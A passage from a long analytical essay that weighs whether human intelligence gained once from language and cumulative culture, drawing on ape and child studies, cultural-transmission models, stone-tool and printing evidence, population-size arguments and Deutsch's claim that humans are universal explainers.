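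Kanzi is good evidence against the idea that apes lack only a culture that would teach them. He had patient teachers, but an ordinary two-year-old says more than he did. Cantlon and Piantadosi would expect his failure with the peas and sweet potatoes if he could hold fewer things in mind, though difficulty with grammar would look much the same. His successes also show that wild apes are a poor guide to what an ape can learn. But he was one animal living in captivity with humans, and a few trained apes can more easily show that apes can do something than that they can't.

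Deliberately raising a human without language would be monstrous, so the only evidence comes from accidents and crimes. The discussion of *How Smart Are Humans?* includes the case of Genie, an American girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation and never fully acquired a first language. Some researchers guessed that she was born with average intelligence, but at 14 she had a mental age between five and eight.

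Genie was also severely abused and had almost nothing to look at or do, which would presumably have harmed her mind even if someone had talked to her. As with feral children, disability may be part of the explanation. A commenter on the post noted that caretakers in such cases claim to have neglected the children because they didn't speak. If so, the lack of language was partly a cause of the neglect. We therefore can't infer from Genie's case how much intelligence depends on language, let alone that a human without culture would think like an ape. Her mental age compares her only with other children, so it doesn't show how she would compare with a chimpanzee.

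Deaf children whose hearing families know no sign language would be a fairer test, because many grow up with affection and plenty to do. They lack a full language for a time, but they usually invent gestures to communicate with their families, and they can watch how people around them use tools. They can therefore show what language adds to a human mind, but not what that mind would be like without language or culture.

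### What remains of the individual difference

Learning from others takes individual ability, so a child who copies a solution that most chimpanzees don't copy has a mind better suited to that task, whether because of a special social skill, a larger memory or both. The tie on physical tasks therefore doesn't show that individual humans and chimpanzees are about equally able and that culture explains the remaining differences, as a defender of the one-time view might argue. Kanzi's case also suggests that individual ability matters, since he had access to far more human knowledge than any wild ape and could still take in only a small part of it.

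The size of the difference depends on the task. Toddlers and chimpanzees are nearly equal at tracking a hidden reward, but slightly older children learn the odd-one-out rule about eleven times faster than chimpanzees. Neither result can be converted into a share of the overall gap between humans and chimpanzees. For example, a child who needs a tenth as many trials may end up learning ten times as much, or may learn things a chimpanzee never would.

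The further gains we should expect from better cognition depend on why humans and apes differ. If humans mainly have a special talent for absorbing what others know, a mind with more of that talent would gain most by learning existing knowledge that people now fail to learn. If humans mainly have more capacity, a mind with even more might also notice patterns that nobody has noticed yet. The tests can't show which forecast is right, because no subject so far has had more capacity than an ordinary human adult.

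## How sharply language and cumulative culture began

Defenders of the one-time view assume that human ancestors crossed a threshold when their knowledge began to accumulate. But this accumulation could also have come from a long series of small improvements in copying and talking, each useful in itself. If so, there was no single threshold, and there is less reason to think that the large gains are over.

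### How copying errors add up

Suppose a skill passes from person to person, and each attempt to teach it succeeds with probability p. The first failure comes at attempt n with probability p^(n−1) × (1 − p), so on average it comes at attempt 1/(1 − p). In Ngo's example from *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore doubles how long a skill lasts. Raising it to 0.975 doubles that again. Each extra point of accuracy adds more to the skill's expected lifespan than the last, but the curve rises smoothly and has no threshold.

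A threshold appears once each teacher has more than one pupil. If everyone who has a skill tries to teach it to two others, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, each holder produces 2p new holders on average. When p is 0.4, the skill reaches an average of five people, including the first, before it dies out. When p is 0.45, it reaches ten. Above 0.5 it can spread indefinitely, although it may still die out early by chance. With ten pupils per teacher, the threshold is only 0.1.

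*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) simulates a population that starts with two simple skills out of a possible ten. At each of 5,000 steps, the population invents another simple skill, combines two existing skills, modifies one, or loses one. It is more likely to lose skills that are less useful. The loss rate represents copying errors, since skills that people copy badly don't last.

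Cumulative culture developed only when the loss rate was 0.5 or lower, and it became much richer when the rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4. The loss rate explained 75 per cent of the variation in how rich the culture became, while the rate of combining skills explained 30 per cent. The rate of inventing skills from nothing had no significant effect. Laland argues in The Conversation that animals are already inventive enough. For example, a young chimpanzee called Mike rose to the top of his group by banging empty kerosene cans together. Laland thinks animals lack culture like ours because they can't copy such inventions accurately enough to build on them.

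The threshold follows partly from the way the model works. The four rates add up to 1, so at a loss rate of 0.5 a population loses skills as often as it gains them, and it isn't surprising that culture starts to accumulate quickly just below that rate. Loss still mattered most when Lewis and Laland let the rates vary independently. But they knew of no measurements of how accurately different species copy, so the model can't show which side of the threshold chimpanzees are on.

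The kind of creativity also made a difference. In two sets of runs with the same loss rate of 0.4, the number of skills levelled off below a hundred in one and grew exponentially in the other. The population whose skills levelled off relied more on inventing simple skills, of which there were only ten. Once it had all ten, it could add new skills only by combination and modification, and the rates of these two totalled 0.3, less than the rate of loss. In the other population, they totalled 0.5.

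Experiments with people also support the view that accurate copying matters. In some, each participant learns from the previous one how to make something, such as a paper aeroplane or a basket. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, improvements are more likely to accumulate when participants can teach or talk, and in larger or partially connected groups.

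### A simple model of retained knowledge

The following model is only an illustration, but it separates keeping old knowledge from adding to it. If a population has an amount of knowledge K, in the next period it has

(r + g)K + I

where r is the share of old knowledge it retains, g is the number of new ideas that each old one leads to, and I is what people invent from nothing. If r + g is below 1, knowledge levels off at I/(1 − r − g), where losses cancel gains. At 1 or above, it grows without limit. The table shows what happens if I is 1, g is 0.02 and the population starts with no knowledge.

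| Share retained (r) | r + g | Knowledge after 100 periods | Knowledge after 1,000 periods | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 12.5 | 12.5 | levels off at 12.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.99 | 63 | 100 | levels off at 100 |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 100 | 1,000 | grows by 1 each period |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 170 | 2.1 million | grows by 1% each period |
| 1.00 | 1.02 | 312 | 20 billion | grows by 2% each period |

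Crossing the critical point makes little difference at first. After 100 periods, a population that retains 99 per cent of its knowledge has less than three times as much as one that retains 97 per cent, but after 1,000 periods it has about 21,000 times as much.

A population can cross that point without copying better. If it retains 97 per cent, raising g from 0.02 to 0.04 has the same effect as raising r to 0.99. So if human ancestors did cross a threshold, they may have done it by getting better at deriving new ideas from old ones, rather than by copying better.

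After the crossing, better retention can't help much more, because r cannot exceed 1. Going from 99 per cent to perfect retention doubles the growth rate in the table, but a population can do this only once. Any further increase must come from g, which depends on how many minds are working on existing ideas and how able they are. Greater ability could therefore keep making growth faster after the one-time gain from the crossing. But if new ideas become harder to find as knowledge increases, g will fall and growth may stop.

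Henrich's startup problem may not be the only reason cumulative culture is rare. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) reports that inaccurate copying evolves when learning on one's own is demanding and infrequent, and persists more easily when skills are simple and problems are easy. Many animals may live under these conditions, which would explain why social learning is common but seldom leads to cumulative culture.

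### Did language begin with one mutation?

In their book *Why Only Us* (2016), Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick argue that language began very abruptly. They think its core is an operation called Merge, which joins two units into a new unit that can be combined with others. "Red" and "boat" make "red boat", which can combine with "the", and so on without end. In their view, Merge can't exist in part, so a single mutation in one individual produced it. They think it was first useful for thinking and only later for communication. They also argue that Merge appeared within a span of about 100,000 years, before *Homo sapiens* left Africa, which they consider too little time for several mutations to arise and spread.

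de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested the argument about time while granting its other assumptions. They found that a very helpful mutation would spread easily. By their formula, a mutation that doubles the number of offspring has about a 49 per cent chance of taking over the population, and one that adds 10 per cent has about a 9 per cent chance. But if a mutation helped only with communication, its chances would be far lower, because the first speaker would have nobody to talk to.

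But such a powerful mutation would hardly ever occur. In the model, the share of helpful mutations that increase an individual's number of offspring by at least a fraction s is e^(−30s). About one in 20 increases it by 10 per cent or more, but only about one in ten trillion at least doubles it. The team also simulated random improvements that add up to the same total benefit. Several were needed, and nearly every run included at least one with a benefit of between 10 and 40 per cent. They conclude that language most likely evolved through a modest number of fairly important mutations.

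The figure of 30 is a rough estimate from a small set of virus data. But even if it were 10, which would make the average helpful mutation three times as powerful, only about one in 22,000 helpful mutations would double an individual's number of offspring.

Berwick and Chomsky could avoid this problem by claiming a smaller initial benefit for Merge. A single mutation would be much less improbable if Merge gave the first people who had it only 10 per cent more children, and its larger effects came much later through culture. But then the mutation wouldn't explain a sudden leap. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, doubt that such a leap happened. They point to growing evidence that *Homo sapiens* evolved in several groups and stages, rather than in one burst of symbolic behaviour around 100,000 years ago.

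Every human population has language, so the capacity for it is probably older than the first split among living populations. In 2025 the linguist Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues used genetic studies to date that split to about 135,000 years ago. The capacity had probably evolved by then, and it could be much older. De Boer and colleagues cite researchers who argue that Neanderthals had language too. If they did, the capacity probably goes back to the common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans, at least half a million years ago.

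Other apes may have some of the ingredients of language. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that wild bonobos combine calls so that one modifies the meaning of another, much as "bad" in "bad cook" describes the person's cooking rather than their character. Another team reported the same year that wild chimpanzees also combine calls to change their meaning. Neither finding shows that apes can keep building larger units out of smaller ones, as people do.

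*How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014), which Berwick and Chomsky wrote with two colleagues, argues that language isn't the same as communication and that the evolution of communication can't explain syntax. If they are right, we can learn little from ape calls about how Merge began. But the calls make a gradual origin easier to imagine, because combining even two units can be useful, as it is for toddlers, who communicate a great deal with two-word sentences.

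### What stone tools show

Stone tools provide a much longer record than any evidence of language. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) looked for when tools became more complex than we would expect without cumulative culture. They counted the steps in 62 toolmaking methods from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology*. Their baseline was chimpanzees' tools and experiments with random flaking and inexperienced toolmakers, which involved one to six steps.

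| Period | Steps needed to make a tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

Paige and Perreault conclude that cumulative culture began around 600,000 years ago. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) adds that hearths, wooden structures and stone blades with handles appear in the same broad period. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* also dates it to this period, between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, partly because attaching a stone to a stick with adhesive is very hard to learn just by watching. But Lewis and Laland report that many archaeologists think *Homo erectus*, which made symmetrical hand axes from about 1.8 million years ago, already benefited from cumulative culture.

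The change 600,000 years ago was probably less abrupt than it looks in the table, because the last row covers everything since then, including quite recent tools. One example in Scientific American is a blade from Finland, about 10,000 years old, that took 19 steps to make. If the maximum rose from four steps to seven over 1.2 million years, and then to 18 over 600,000, it rose about seven times as fast in the later period, but by less than two steps every 100,000 years. Some of the increase may also come from a larger sample of finds, which is more likely to include an unusually complex tool.

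The baseline could also make cumulative culture look younger than it is. The inexperienced toolmakers were modern humans, and an australopith may not have been able to invent a tool that a modern human can work out alone. Knowledge about plants, wood and animal skins could also have accumulated for a long time without leaving a trace. Paige and Perreault's date is therefore stronger evidence that culture was accumulating by then than that it began then.

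People may have preserved toolmaking skills for a very long time before they improved them much. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates that Oldowan tools, the simple flaked tools of early Africa, first appeared between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the African Oldowan record long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost the skill. Repeated reinvention could also have produced a record without gaps. But if each generation did learn the skill from the one before, early humans kept it for more than a million years while adding very little. In the retention model, r would have been high and g very low.

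### What animals can learn from each other

Two experiments published in March 2024 cast doubt on the idea that other animals can learn only what they might have invented alone. If that idea were true, humans would differ sharply from other animals.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a box that dispensed peanuts. To get the nuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and push it back. None of them succeeded in three months. The team then trained one female in each of the two groups, and 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill within two months. Each had watched at least nine successful attempts first. But a chimpanzee called Maggie watched 289 and never managed it.

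Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, ran a similar experiment with a box containing sugar solution. To reach the sugar, a bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, and then push a red tab. No bee worked out how to open the box by itself, even in a colony that had 24 days to try. Of 15 bees that foraged beside a trained bee, five learned to open it. All five had followed bees that squeezed past both tabs in a single movement, which may have made it easier to connect the blue tab with the reward. They may not have needed to imitate, because an observer that stayed close behind its teacher ended up making the same movements.

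Accurate copying may matter less when many individuals are watching. Only about a fifth of the untrained chimpanzees learned to use the box, so a trained chimpanzee with one observer would usually have failed to pass the skill on. But two trained chimpanzees were enough for 14 others to learn it.

Chimpanzees may still be unable to learn harder skills from others. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* reports that four chimpanzees failed to learn to make sharp stone tools after people showed them how. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also leave open whether their chimpanzees copied the actions or learned something simpler, such as which objects mattered.

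Both 2024 experiments tested whether animals could learn a difficult skill, not whether they could improve it. People designed the solution and taught it to the first animals. For culture to accumulate, an animal would have to find a better method and others would have to adopt it. Homing pigeons do something like this. In an experiment described by Bridges and colleagues, pairs of pigeons found more efficient routes home more quickly when researchers kept replacing one bird with a newcomer. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduced the effect with simulated birds that had no sophisticated communication or thought. But a route cannot get shorter than a straight line, and a single pigeon might have found the best route alone.

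In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) argue that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain our success. They think human culture is special because it is open-ended. Morgan told SciTechDaily that animal cultures eventually run into constraints, whereas human culture "never has to stop, it just keeps going".

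Open-ended culture is compatible with a threshold. In the retention model, knowledge levels off below the critical point and keeps growing above it. But the pigeons' routes stop improving because there is nothing left to improve, not because the birds forget them. To avoid that kind of limit, people have to keep finding new uses for old ideas, and how well they do so probably depends partly on individual ability. We can therefore accept Morgan and Feldman's proposal without giving culture all the credit. We also can't tell from observation that human culture will keep growing forever, since it may have a limit we haven't reached.

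### A slow change with a late, large effect

The evidence fits a slow change with a late, large effect better than a sudden step or a steady rise. Language probably took more than one mutation, and even the faster growth in tool complexity was spread over hundreds of thousands of years. Farming, writing and industry, though, all came in roughly the last 12,000 years, about 2 per cent of the time since Paige and Perreault's date for cumulative culture. Henrich's feedback between brains and culture could explain a slow start, but brains were not growing during those 12,000 years.

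In the retention model, a long delay can follow a real threshold because growth just above the critical point is slow at first. But a single crossing followed by steady growth can't be the whole explanation. If a generation lasts 25 years, there have been about 24,000 generations in the last 600,000 years. If knowledge had grown by 0.1 per cent in each, it would have increased about 26 billion-fold. At 1 per cent a generation, it would have increased by a factor with more than a hundred digits.

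Nobody can measure knowledge in such units, but an increase from seven steps to 18 in making tools doesn't suggest growth on that scale. For most of this time, human groups were probably close to the critical point, adding knowledge in some places and losing it in others, as the Polar Inuit lost the kayak. Later, something must have raised the share of knowledge they kept or the rate at which it led to new ideas. If the first crossing brought only slow and fragile growth, most of the gain came from whatever changed afterwards.

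## Writing, printing and larger populations

Printing improved the transfer of knowledge long after people had learned to talk, when their brains were no longer growing. Yudkowsky uses it to challenge the view that human intelligence gained only once from language and culture. If learning to talk was the decisive threshold, he asks, why did printing, followed by the industrial revolution, seem to bring much larger returns than speech or writing?

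A defender of the one-time view can answer that a small percentage improvement adds a lot when there is already a lot to improve. Suppose Europeans in 1450 had a thousand times as much knowledge as the first speakers. If printing increased that by just 1 per cent, it would add ten times as much knowledge as the first speakers had. Printing would look more impressive than speech, even though speech had made the thousandfold growth possible.

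Printing may not explain industrialisation either. Chinese printers were using woodblocks some seven centuries before Gutenberg, yet Britain industrialised first, about three centuries after him. Better transfer of knowledge may have been necessary for industry, but it clearly wasn't enough.

### What writing added

A skill that nobody has written down can disappear when the last person who remembers it dies, as happened when the Polar Inuit lost the ability to build kayaks. Writing stores knowledge outside the brain, where it can survive generations in which nobody learns it. For some 1,800 years nobody could read Babylonian mathematics, until scholars deciphered the script in the nineteenth century. The texts included methods for solving quadratic equations. Writing also makes copying more exact, because a scribe can check a copy against the original, and it lets people learn from authors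 they will never meet.

These benefits came slowly. For several centuries the scribes of Mesopotamia wrote little except accounts and word lists, and in most societies only a small minority could read until recently.

In their 1963 essay *The Consequences of Literacy*, Jack Goody and Ian Watt argued that writing changed how people think. They claimed that people without written records unknowingly change their accounts of the past to fit the present. Around 1900, the Gonja of northern Ghana said that the founder of their state had seven sons, one for each of its seven divisions. Two of the divisions then disappeared, and sixty years later the Gonja said that he had five sons. With written records, people can notice such contradictions. Goody and Watt thought this helped the ancient Greeks separate history from myth and develop formal logic.

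It is hard to tell whether literacy itself has such effects, because most people learn to read at school, where they learn much else. The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole described an exception, the Vai of Liberia, in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981). The Vai invented their own script in the nineteenth century and teach it to one another at home. Some Vai could read only this script, some had learned Arabic to study the Qur'an, some had learned English at school, and many could not read at all.

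Scribner and Cole gave all these groups tests of memory, classification and logic. People who could read only the Vai script did about as well on most of the tests as people who couldn't read. Schooling made more difference, especially when people had to explain their answers. But literacy helped with tasks that resembled what people used it for. Those who wrote letters in Vai were better at explaining a board game to someone who had never seen it, and those who had memorised the Qur'an were better at remembering words in order.

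Writing therefore seems to have increased what people could learn from one another more than it increased their general ability. But the Vai used their script mainly for letters and records, and had no large literature to compare and criticise. Goody and Watt were describing changes that happen over centuries in a society with such a literature, and a test of individual readers can't rule those out.

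### Printing and the growth of cities

The effects of printing are easier to measure. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) reports that the price of books fell by two thirds between 1450 and 1500. Economists had found no sign that printing raised the productivity or income of whole countries, so Dittmar looked at cities. Books were heavy and easily damaged by damp, and carrying them 360 kilometres could raise their price by a fifth, so people in a city with its own press had much better access to print. Dittmar used population to measure a city's success because few wage records survive and cities grew mainly by attracting migrants.

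Dittmar found that cities with presses by 1500 grew about 20 per cent more over the next century than similar cities without them. The cities with presses had shown no clear growth advantage in the century before. But printers might have chosen cities that were already likely to prosper, so Dittmar also used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked. The recipe for the metal used in type was a trade secret. The early printers were almost all Germans, and most had learned it from Gutenberg's circle or from former apprentices. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get presses early, for reasons that had little to do with their prospects.

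Cities closer to Mainz grew faster after printing began, whereas before then a city's growth had no clear connection to its distance from Mainz. If presses were the only reason for this change, having a press increased a city's growth over the century by about 78 percentage points. When Dittmar repeated the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg, he found no significant effect.

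The figure of 78 is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to more than 200. Nearly all the advantage went to ports. Among 45 port cities, the 16 with early presses ended the sixteenth century about four times as large as they would otherwise have been, but in cities without ports the effect was small and might have been zero. Dittmar attributes this to the hundreds of manuals that printers produced between 1480 and 1550. The manuals taught merchants to convert currencies, calculate interest and keep accounts, which was most useful where trade was cheapest.

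A city can also grow at the expense of its neighbours. If merchants moved from towns without presses to towns with them, some of the growth Dittmar measured was only relocation. But comparing cities misses any benefit that reached all of them, such as a scientific discovery that spread across Europe in print. Printing also helped spread the Reformation, and the religious wars that followed emptied some of the cities where printers worked.

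So better ways of passing on knowledge still brought benefits after speech and writing, though Dittmar's results don't show that print brought more than speech or writing had. Print also failed to pass on a good deal of knowledge. Industrial skills spread mainly when skilled workers moved, and the first known printed instructions for casting type appeared in 1540, about ninety years after Gutenberg started.

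### How many people it takes to keep a skill

Printing increased the number of people from whom anyone could learn. In 2004 Henrich used the case of Tasmania to argue that this number matters a great deal. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The archaeologist Rhys Jones believed that its people's technology then slowly declined. They stopped making bone tools, for example, and apparently stopped eating fish. Henrich proposed that the island's population, which was probably about 4,000 when Europeans arrived, was too small to maintain difficult skills.

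In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Learners typically fall short of that person by an amount α, but their results vary, with a spread of β, and a few do better than their teacher. The best of them becomes the next generation's teacher. In a population of N people, the average change in skill per generation is

β(0.577 + ln N) − α

where 0.577 comes from the shape of the curve Henrich chose for learners' results. When this is negative, the skill declines. Setting it to zero gives the smallest population that can keep the skill, which is e^(α/β − 0.577).

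| Typical shortfall divided by spread (α/β) | Smallest population that keeps the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 9 | 4,550 |
| 11 | 33,600 |

A population of 4,000 would keep a skill with a ratio of 7 and gradually lose one with a ratio of 9, so each skill has its own population threshold. Better copying can make up for a smaller population. If written instructions lowered the ratio from 9 to 7, about a seventh as many people could keep the skill alive, and learners with better memories might have the same effect. Skill depends on the logarithm of population, so each additional person helps less. Growing from half a billion people to eight billion adds as much as growing from 250 to 4,000.

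Evidence from the Pacific fits the model fairly well. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island societies. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only five and a half times as many kinds of tool. Contact between islands seemed to help too. Chuuk was in regular contact with other islands and had 40 kinds of tool for 9,200 people, while the more isolated Manus had 28 for 13,000. But the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people and plenty of contact, had only 19. Ten societies are too few to settle much, and better fishing tools may also have allowed populations to grow.

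Experiments can test whether group size itself affects how well skills survive and improve. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues showed players how to make a simple virtual arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. The players then practised in groups of two, four, eight or 16, and could see how other members of their group had done. Larger groups were more likely to keep both skills and to improve on them. In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), Muthukrishna and Henrich describe a related experiment that began with experts. When each learner had fewer people to learn from, skill fell faster and settled at a lower level. They add that group size may matter little when a task is easy. Groups of 16 are also too small to show what happens when a population grows from millions to billions.

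### The case against population size

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object that Henrich's result depends on whom people copy. In simulations, larger populations were no more skilled if children copied only the parent of their own sex, or if everyone copied the most common behaviour. If people copied others at random, population size mattered only within a certain range. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents, at least at first. Fijian villagers do seek out successful people to learn about fishing, yams and medicinal plants, but hunter-gatherers elsewhere learn in many other ways.

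The critics also doubt that a less skilled population would switch to simpler tools. Suppose an epidemic kills some of a group's best net-makers and the group's daily catch falls from 100 fish to 90. The survivors might practise more, trade for what they lack, or carry on as before because there are fewer people to feed. A growing population would not always choose more complicated tools either. Inuit hunters tied floats to their harpoons to stop seals from diving, but beyond some point each extra float made the harpoon harder to use.

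According to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), the Tasmanian record also conflicts with the predictions of these models. Defenders of the models reply that the relevant population is the people who share information, which a census doesn't measure. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because archaeologists can rarely tell how many people a prehistoric toolmaker had watched.

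These criticisms are a serious problem for the explanation of Tasmania, but they matter less after the invention of writing. A child in a small band may have only a parent to learn from, whereas a student with a library can learn geometry from Euclid. Henrich assumes that people copy the most skilled person, and books make that assumption more realistic. A large population may therefore have become more valuable once people could read.

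### Is it better to be social than smart?

Muthukrishna and Henrich extend the argument from keeping skills to inventing things. They compare a society to a brain whose neurons are people, and argue that new ideas come mostly from luck, small improvements and combinations of existing ideas. At least 22 people made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Newton and Leibniz each worked out calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Malthus on population. In this "collective brain", invention speeds up when people have more contacts, copy more accurately and tolerate more variety.

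Muthukrishna made the claim more bluntly in LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016): "To be an innovator, it's better to be social rather than smart." He and Henrich also argue that being social makes people smarter. When Norway extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, pupils' IQ scores rose by an estimated 3.7 points for each extra year of schooling. Average scores have risen by about three points a decade since the tests began, too fast for genetic change to explain. Muthukrishna and Henrich conclude that IQ tests measure how much of a culture's useful knowledge a person has absorbed, rather than a general ability independent of culture.

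An example in Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* shows how contacts can outweigh ability. He imagines a population of Geniuses, each with a 10 per cent chance of making a certain invention in a lifetime, and a population of Butterflies, each with a 0.1 per cent chance. A Genius has one friend and a Butterfly has ten. Anyone can learn the invention from a friend who has it, with a 50 per cent chance of success. If a is the chance of inventing alone and f is the number of friends, the share p of people who end up with the invention satisfies

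p = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − p/2)^f

The first two rows of the table are Henrich's cases. The others exchange the numbers of friends.

| Population | Friends | Share who end up with the invention |
|---|---|---|
| Geniuses | 1 | 18% |
| Butterflies | 10 | 99.9% |
| Geniuses | 10 | 99.9% |
| Butterflies | 1 | 0.2% |

With ten friends each, Geniuses and Butterflies do equally well because the example follows a single invention that even a Butterfly can make. In populations of a million each, about 100,000 Geniuses would invent it on their own, compared with about 1,000 Butterflies. If there were many possible inventions, some of them far harder, well-connected Geniuses would make some that no Butterfly ever would. Ability therefore still affects how many inventions there are to spread, even though contacts determine how widely each one spreads.

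Simultaneous discovery has a similar limitation as evidence. It suggests that Europe would have had calculus without Newton, but not that it would have had calculus without anyone of his ability. Muthukrishna and Henrich note that only two people among millions discovered it. They don't deny that individual differences matter, and they admit that much of their account of invention relies on well-known cases, because nobody has studied a random sample.

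The rise in IQ scores weakens one way of separating culture from cognition. If schools and books improve people's reasoning, then better transfer of knowledge also raises individual ability, and some of the gains from printing and schooling are also gains from better cognition. The results from the Vai suggest that literacy alone doesn't improve reasoning, at least where there is little to read.

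### More researchers for the same progress

There are now far more researchers than ever before, and they can exchange results instantly, so progress should be accelerating if more minds and better connections reliably speed up discovery. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured progress per researcher. They divided a field's rate of improvement by its number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers.

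For decades the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41. They concluded that research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth steady.

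Whether this shows steeply falling returns depends on the unit. Doubling every two years for 40 years makes a chip about a million times as dense. If 18 times as many researchers still achieve the same percentage growth, each adds about 58,000 times as many transistors per chip in a year as a researcher did at the start. Percentages are more suitable for the economy as a whole, because they show what happens to living standards. Growth per researcher in the whole economy also fell by more than a change of unit can explain. If each researcher had kept adding the same fixed amount to productivity, percentage growth per researcher would have fallen only as fast as productivity rose, and American productivity has risen far less than 41-fold since the 1930s.

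In the retention model, this would mean that each old idea leads to fewer new ones as knowledge grows. One possible reason is that researchers have more to learn before they can add anything. Muthukrishna and Henrich suggest that societies offset this with more teaching, longer education and narrower specialisation. Another possible reason is that people found the easy ideas first. A mind that learned faster would master existing knowledge sooner, and might also find ideas too hard for today's researchers. But Bloom and colleagues counted researchers and couldn't vary their ability, so their results can't show how much a more able researcher would achieve.

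### One threshold, several or a continuous return?

This record looks more like continuing substantial gains than one threshold followed by minor refinements. Printing brought measurable gains long after people had speech and writing, and in experiments larger groups kept and improved more skills. Yudkowsky doubts that a species as young as ours is already 99 per cent of the way over any threshold, rather than 10 per cent or 0.03 per cent. Nobody can measure such a percentage, but 99 seems too high for our progress in sharing knowledge.

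Several thresholds are harder to tell apart from a continuous return, because many small thresholds can add up to a smooth rise. In Henrich's model, each skill requires a certain number of people, so a society with thousands of skills could keep a few more whenever its population grew slightly. Even printing was sudden only in some respects. Gutenberg's press was new, but the price of Dutch books, which had fallen by two thirds by 1500, halved again over the next three centuries.

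The last few thousand years are best described as a period of continuous gains that depended on ever more people and better ways of connecting them. This counts against the idea that humans had most of the benefit of sharing knowledge as soon as they could talk. It gives little support to the idea that better brains keep bringing gains, since brains hardly changed. Yudkowsky mentions the economist Gregory Clark's suggestion that natural selection made the British more conscientious before the industrial revolution, but considers any such genetic change a small part of the explanation.

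The number of researchers can't keep growing for long. The world has roughly ten million, and if that number doubled every 13 years, it would equal today's entire world population in about 130 years. Well before then, keeping up the pace of progress would require researchers who share knowledge better or can each do more with it.

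## Universal reasoning and differences in individual ability

More capable researchers would help only if ability still makes a difference once everyone can read the same books. The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks differences in ability don't limit what people can eventually understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation, given enough time and memory. If humans have this property, called universality, they crossed the last threshold of its kind long ago. Other minds might think faster or remember more, but they couldn't understand anything that humans can't.

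### The analogy with computers

Part of Deutsch's argument comes from computing. A computer has only a few basic operations, such as reading a symbol, writing a symbol and choosing the next instruction according to what it has read. Everything else it does is a series of these. It can multiply 23 by 4, for example, by adding 23 four times, and it can add by working through the digits one by one. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that a single machine could imitate every other machine of this sort. It uses a description of the other machine to look up what that machine would do next, and it needs enough room to write down the results. Computer scientists call such a machine universal. Two universal computers may differ enormously in speed and memory, but given enough time and storage, each can complete any calculation that the other can.

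The science-fiction writer Greg Egan said in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009) that his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that minds are similar. Billion-year-old aliens would know a great deal that people don't, but he thinks people with patience and "a very large notebook" could make sense of whatever the aliens told them. Under the "General Intelligence Theorem" in Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), a human-level mind can think about anything thinkable. Yudkowsky points out that this is why the novel's future has human-level minds running on fast computers but no superintelligences.

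Deutsch extends the argument from computers to minds by adding that all thinking is computation and that brains are universal computers. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he concludes that human brains can think anything an AI could, limited only by speed and memory.

*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes at length Deutsch's reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch says that if human brains lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If brains lack something that no machine could supply, he argues, part of the world has no explanation, and believing in such a part is like believing in the supernatural.

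But that doesn't follow, because quantum theory is an explanation even though no chimpanzee can grasp it. Deutsch would say that chimpanzees, unlike humans, can't create explanations at all, but the dispute is over whether humans can reach every explanation. One participant in the discussion remarked that if there were something no human could think of, no human could check by thinking of it.

### Following the steps without understanding them

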